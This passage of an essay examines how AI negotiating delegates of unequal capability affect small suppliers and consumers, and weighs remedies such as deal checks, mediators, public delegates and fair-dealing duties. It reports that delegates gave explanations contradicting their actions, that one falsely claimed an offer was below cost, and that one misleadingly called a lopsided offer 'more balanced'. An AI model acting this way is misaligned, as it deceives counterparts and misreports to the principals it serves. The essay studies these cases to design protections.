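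*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) takes a similar view. It cites early evidence that the side with the worse agent loses predictably, though "predictably" is too strong for models from different companies. The paper leaves open whether this inequality is more troubling than existing kinds, and presents agents as a way to reduce the power online platforms have over their users.

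The pressure to buy the strongest delegate depends largely on what people did before they had delegates. Someone who always paid the list price can gain from a weak delegate even if the seller's is better, as long as the list price remains available. Small suppliers may instead end up worse off. Liang and Xu observe that automation lets firms negotiate with suppliers that were once too small to be worth the effort. A supplier whose terms nobody used to question may now face a retailer's delegate that can question all of them, and a cheap delegate of its own might recover only part of what it loses.

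## What could protect the side with the weaker model

A small supplier with a weak delegate has several possible protections, which differ in who has to cooperate. The supplier can put a check on its own delegate without asking anyone. It needs the marketplace to change the rules of trading, and the retailer's consent to bring in a mediator. A duty of fair dealing would have to bind the retailer, which has the least to gain from it.

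### A check before the deal binds

The simplest protection is ordinary software that blocks any deal outside a limit the principal has entered. It works equally well against strong and weak counterparts, whether the counterpart persuaded the delegate to accept a bad deal or the delegate made the mistake alone.

Even recent models need software to check the deals they accept. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) had ten models bargain over single items and used software to block any deal that would leave a side worse off than no deal. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept such a deal 13 times in 270 negotiations with a copy of itself, and the software stopped it each time. In 11 of those cases, the model recommended refusing the offer in its written explanation while trying to accept it.

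In one case the buyer valued the item at 41.40 but accepted a price of 55, even though it had calculated in its private notes that it would lose 13.60. The seller's cost was 35, so a price of 38 would have left both better off. The software blocked the acceptance, but that was the last message allowed, so both sides got nothing. Fewer deals would be lost to such a check if the marketplace left time for another offer, or if the software made the offer itself, as it did in one of Shi and colleagues' tests.

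Checking acceptances doesn't prevent the opposite mistake of refusing a good offer. Another Sonnet 5 seller, with a cost of 22.40, turned down a final offer of 26 and gave as its reason that the offer was below cost. Software could warn a delegate that is about to refuse an offer better than its limit, but only in the last round, because refusing such offers earlier is a normal part of haggling.

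The check also depends on an accurate limit. A price limit is easy to enter, but a supply contract needs an estimate of expected sales, and many people aren't sure what their old bicycle is worth. The delegates in Project Swap often misjudged their principals' tastes, so letting a delegate guess its own limit would be unwise.

A check that only blocks deals outside a limit can't improve a bad price within it. The mid-tier models in Liang and Xu's study rarely agreed to a loss, so a profit check on GPT-5-mini would have blocked almost nothing. GPT-5.2 would still have taken a larger share of the surplus from GPT-5-mini than from another GPT-5.2.

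### What delegates may say and what they may know

A marketplace could allow delegates to send only numbers, so that they can't use words to persuade each other or to hide a prompt injection. This does little for a delegate that concedes too easily on price, because the companies in Liang and Xu's study finished in the same order without words. Delegates also reach slightly fewer deals this way. The form of the negotiation may matter too, since Zhang and colleagues found that treaty bargaining was more stable than their other games when models differed in capability.

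A marketplace can also control what each side learns about the other. It seems natural to think that openness protects the weak, but Erdogan and colleagues found that it often makes delegates greedier. In their auction, three buyers and three sellers each submitted one sealed price. Software paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, and so on down the list, and a pair traded if the bid was at least as high as the asking price. In one version the delegates knew only how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost. In another they knew everyone's exact figures. All six traders in each market ran on the same model:

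| Model | Share of possible gains with rankings only | Share with exact figures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

Exact figures reduced the total for nine of the ten models, all except Gemini 3.7 Flash. The pairings were nearly always good, but sellers asked for more than buyers bid. In the 100/60 sale, a seller who knows the buyer would pay 100 might ask for 90, while a buyer who knows the cost is 60 might bid 70, so the sale fails.

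In bargaining between two delegates, the effect of exact figures depended on the model. Erdogan and colleagues scored each result as

score = 4 × seller's share × buyer's share

with zero for no deal. In the 100/60 sale, a price of 80 scores 1, a price of 90 scores 0.75, and a price of 98 scores 0.19. With up to six messages, telling both sides the exact figures, and not merely that a profitable price existed, raised the average score for seven of the ten models. GPT-6 Sol's rose from 0.71 to 0.83. But Grok 4.7's fell from 0.71 to 0.17, even though it now reached a deal every time instead of 80% of the time. Its deals had become extremely lopsided.

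These games are between copies of one model, so the unequal results come from position. When GPT-5.1 played with exact figures and only two messages per game, sellers took 97.3% of the surplus if they went first and 0.4% if they went second. The side that went first made the only offer. With six messages, the shares were 74.5% and 32.6%. That 42-point gap is still far larger than the gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini. The side that goes first also makes the last offer in the longer game, because the sixth message can only accept or reject. A marketplace that allows more rounds and draws lots for the last offer might therefore help a weak delegate more than a better model would, though nobody has tested this with unequal models.

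Erdogan and colleagues paired GPT-5.1, Grok 4.3, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash with one another in all six combinations. When the surplus was small, exact figures raised the bargaining score for every pair, probably because a narrow range of acceptable prices is hard to find without them. When the surplus was large, as in the 100/60 sale, exact figures lowered the score by 13 to 28 points out of 100 for the three pairs that included GPT-5.1 and raised it by 2 to 9 points for the other three. In the auctions, all six combinations lost 5 to 15% of the possible gains.

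These results don't show which model gained, because the study averages over both assignments of roles, and the score falls by the same amount whether GPT-5.1 takes advantage of Sonnet or the reverse. Each bargaining figure is also based on only five combinations of cost and value. The study is good evidence that a marketplace shouldn't publish everyone's limits by default, but it doesn't show how much secrecy would help the weaker model.

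There is better evidence that one-sided leaks are harmful. In another auction test with four models, giving the exact figures only to the buyers lowered the sellers' share for every model, and giving them only to the sellers raised it. A weak delegate that reveals its budget creates this situation, so a marketplace could help by blocking messages that contain a principal's limit.

Secrecy reduces the total gains when a deal has many parts. When delegates traded ten kinds of goods instead of two, exact figures increased the total gains for nine of the ten models, since there were far more possible exchanges to search through. Parties to a complicated contract therefore need somebody who knows what both of them want, preferably somebody who isn't bargaining.

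### A neutral third party

Erdogan and colleagues tested a mediator, a third copy of the same model instructed to maximize the two sides' total gains. It proposed one trade, which went ahead only if both delegates accepted. When given exact figures, the mediator came close to the maximum total for all four models tested. With less information, it did worse than direct negotiation because it had no chance to learn by haggling. However, a large total can still leave the weaker side with a small share.

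Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, tested a mediator that steps in after the bargaining ends. The negotiators were people recruited online in January 2026. A seller who had bought a web domain by mistake haggled with a small business owner over text chat. Half of the participants kept whatever deal they made. For the rest, GPT-4.1 interviewed each side privately about what else mattered to them, and a second GPT-4.1 agent used both interviews to write a revised contract. The revision replaced the original only if both sides accepted it.

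The idea comes from the negotiation scholar Howard Raiffa, who called it a post-settlement settlement in 1985. Suppose the buyer has a tight deadline because it needs the domain for a product launch. While the price is open, the buyer will hide the deadline, because the seller could use it to hold out for more. Once the price is fixed, the buyer can safely mention the deadline, and the seller may turn out to want a quick sale too.

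Both sides accepted the mediator's revision in 65 of 75 pairs. The price stayed the same in 73 of the proposals and fell in the other two. The mediator mostly added practical terms, such as when to close, how to pay and who would handle the transfer. All 75 proposals had such terms, compared with 12 of the original agreements. On a seven-point scale, average satisfaction with the final agreement was 5.64 with the mediator and 4.90 without, and people also rated the agreement as fairer. Earlier software for the same purpose, which made people reopen the negotiation themselves, did much worse. Yang and Nyarko cite a study in which only 21 of 163 pairs with an inefficient deal improved it.

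Some of the extra satisfaction may come from the interview itself, since the other group had no similar conversation and people may like the attention. The experiment also measured what people said about their deals, not what the deals were worth to them. The acceptance rate is harder to dismiss, although it is easy to accept a free "win-win" offer in a fictional sale.

A mediator of this kind makes up for only some of the weaker side's loss, because the price hardly ever moved. Suppose the seller's delegate has sold at 68, which leaves the seller with 8 and the buyer with 32. If the mediator finds a quick closing that is worth 3 to each, they end up with 11 and 35. The seller is better off, but an even split of the original 40 would have brought 20.

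The veto should stop the revision from making anyone worse off if whoever holds it can judge the new terms. In Yang and Nyarko's experiment, the participants judged the terms themselves. A weak delegate with the veto could accept a bad revision for the same reasons it accepts bad deals, so the principal should probably decide. A strong delegate might also try to manipulate the mediator in its interview, or hold back attractive terms during the haggling to look generous later. These are guesses, since the experiment had no AI delegates, but anyone running such a service for them would have to test for both tactics.

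A mediator also has to be trustworthy. Yang and Nyarko describe a long-running dispute among lawyers over whether a company can owe loyalty to its users and profits to its shareholders. They think this conflict is less of a problem for an intermediary that serves two people in a single transaction and doesn't make money from their information. It would be more of a problem if a retailer supplied the mediator for negotiations with its own suppliers.

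### Public delegates and matched opponents

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* mentions two remedies for the capability gap, but warns that a solution is unlikely to come easily. One, which it credits to Krier (2025), is a baseline service that would give everyone access to a delegate of some minimum quality. The other is a credential system that would let a delegate deal only with others of similar capability.

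How much a baseline service helps depends on its quality. A fairly cheap public delegate with a price check could prevent most outright mistakes, but one that gets its users a fair share of the surplus would cost more. In Project Deal, a public delegate running Opus would have recovered what Haiku users lost on price, while one running Haiku would not have helped them. The provider would also have to upgrade the service whenever the other side's delegates improved.

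A public delegate would also be an easy target. If millions of people used the same one, a retailer could practice against it thousands of times and learn exactly when it gives in, becoming the sort of specialized rival that Hadfield and Koh describe. The provider could make this harder by varying how the delegate opens and concedes between users.

Matching would leave the weak delegates alone and change whom they meet. Would a stronger party accept it? Suppose that a strong delegate moves the price in the 100/60 sale by 6 when it meets a weak one, and that two weak delegates fail to close one sale in five:

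| Pairing | Average gain for a side with a strong delegate | Average gain for a side with a weak delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Strong meets weak | 26 | 14 |
| Strong meets strong | 20 | |
| Weak meets weak | | 16 |

Under these assumptions, each strong party loses 6 from matching and each weak party gains 2, so strong parties would refuse. The total falls because weak delegates lose deals that a strong partner would have closed. If weak delegates were as good at closing deals as strong ones, the weak side would gain the full 6, but the strong side would still have no reason to agree.

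The side with the weaker model can insist on matched models only if it has something the other side can't easily get elsewhere. The owner of a rare stamp could refuse to deal with anything above a mid-tier model, and a collector would switch to a weaker delegate rather than lose the stamp. A small supplier to a large retailer has no such leverage and would need the marketplace or the law to impose the rule.

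Giving both sides the same model doesn't guarantee an even split. Based on Liang and Xu's self-play results, the price in the 100/60 sale would be about 63 with Qwen3-Max on both sides and about 85 with GPT-5.2 on both. A seller in a marketplace that gave both sides Qwen3-Max would do worse than a seller using GPT-5-mini against GPT-5.2. A useful credential would have to record how a delegate performs as a buyer and as a seller, and general capability would be a poor substitute.

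The rating would also have to be hard to fake. A principal could earn a low rating with a weak model and then bargain with a strong one, so the marketplace would need to verify which model is running. *The Agentic Web* proposes that agents identify themselves and their principals to the platforms they visit, and according to the paper, the technology for identifying agents exists. But showing the rating to the counterpart could hurt the weaker side. A buyer who can't tell weak sellers from strong ones may not bother to contest a weak seller's floor, and a visible rating would end that protection. The marketplace should therefore keep the ratings private and do the matching itself.

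### Duties on the stronger side

Developers could instead train or instruct strong delegates not to take unfair advantage. In October 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about this. According to *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), which relays the report, two people with knowledge of the matter said the company wanted to understand how lawyers press a client's case while respecting the need for a reasonable outcome. *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese account of the same report, describes the aim as "negotiation norms" for models that deal with each other. Anthropic declined to comment, so its aims are known only through unnamed sources.

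"Unfair advantage" could mean several things, some much easier to prohibit than others. A ban on lying and prompt injection would be fairly clear, and it would apply to some of what current models do. In one of Erdogan and colleagues' trades, GPT-5.1 called its counteroffer "more balanced" when the offer raised its own share of the gains from 26.7% to 93.3%. The counterpart, another GPT-5.1, objected and got a more even deal, but a weaker model might not have objected.

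Honesty can even help the side that would have lied. The Sonnet 5 seller that refused 26 had earlier told the buyer that 25 was below its cost, although it had recognized in its private notes that it would make a profit of 2.60. In its own notes, the buyer treated the claim as evidence that the cost was above 25. It offered 26, the seller refused, and both lost a profitable sale. One conversation is weak evidence, but in cases like this a ban on false claims about cost would not leave either principal worse off.

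A duty not to take too much of the surplus is far harder to write. To leave the buyer at least a quarter of the surplus, a seller's delegate has to know the most the buyer would pay. If it asks, the buyer has good reason to name a low figure. A more practical rule could require the delegate to point out visible mistakes before accepting, such as when the counterpart offers more than the asking price or contradicts itself about the quantity.

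Any such duty can conflict with loyalty. *The Agentic Web* draws on agency law, the rules for people who act on behalf of others, under which an agent owes its principal loyalty, care and obedience. A seller's delegate that stops at 80 when the buyer would pay 90 gives away 10 of the seller's money. The conflict disappears if the principal agreed to the limits beforehand. According to Colliander, Anthropic has explored having users sign a document, much like a power of attorney, that confirms the delegate's task and the rules it must follow. Anthropic is also weighing how often a delegate should check with its principal, and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid".

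Project Swap gives some idea of how much a principal loses when their delegate is considerate. Anthropic told half of the delegates to be ruthless and the other half to make sure everyone got a book they liked. Colliander reports that the ruthless ones did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while moving from Haiku to Opus brought six times as much. Some of the considerate delegates knowingly took books their principals had ranked lower so that nobody would go without one. The loss seems small, but it comes from employees giving books away to colleagues. A firm negotiating a large contract might lose much more, and would then have a good reason to switch to a developer whose delegates were less considerate. The small difference also suggests that asking Opus to be considerate would help a Haiku user much less than giving them Opus.

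### Who answers for a poor delegate

Human agents already face rules about quality. An American stockbroker must seek the best available price for a client, and brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. Colliander reports that Anthropic's researchers compare AI delegates to these human agents in their account of Project Swap. They suggest that delegates may need a similar certificate and a test of whether the delegate has understood its client.

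A certificate would help with errors and with persuasion, since an examiner can count how often a delegate breaks its limits under pressure. A best-price duty is harder to carry over, because a client can compare a broker's price for shares with the public market price, but a used bicycle has no such price. The nearest equivalent is for the developer to rerun the same negotiation with a different model, as Anthropic did in Project Deal. When one developer's models act for both buyer and seller, the developer can't owe both of them the best price, but it could owe both a competent effort.

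Few laws deal with any of this directly. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that policy and legal frameworks for models that transact on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet" (quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*). The proposals in *The Agentic Web* mostly concern whether websites must let people's agents in. *The Agentic Web* describes Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, as close to its own proposals. Neither the proposals nor the Act would set a standard for how well a delegate bargains.

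General consumer law may protect the weaker side in some cases. Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices, which include misleading claims or omissions that are likely to affect a consumer's decision. *The Agentic Web* argues that this could cover platforms that secretly block agents. By the same reasoning, it might cover a provider that promised "the best price" from a delegate it knew negotiated poorly. Section 5 also prohibits unfair practices that cause substantial injury consumers can't reasonably avoid. People can't easily avoid a loss when they can't tell that their delegate is causing it, but a regulator would still have to show that the loss was substantial.

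Jiaxin Pei, who worked on the shopping experiments of Zhu and colleagues, wants firms to be more open about their use of AI, according to Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*. A small supplier that knew the other side was using a model could at least be careful. It would help the supplier more to know how its own delegate performs in the role it is about to play, against the models it is likely to meet. The developer could publish these figures without revealing which delegate a particular supplier has chosen.
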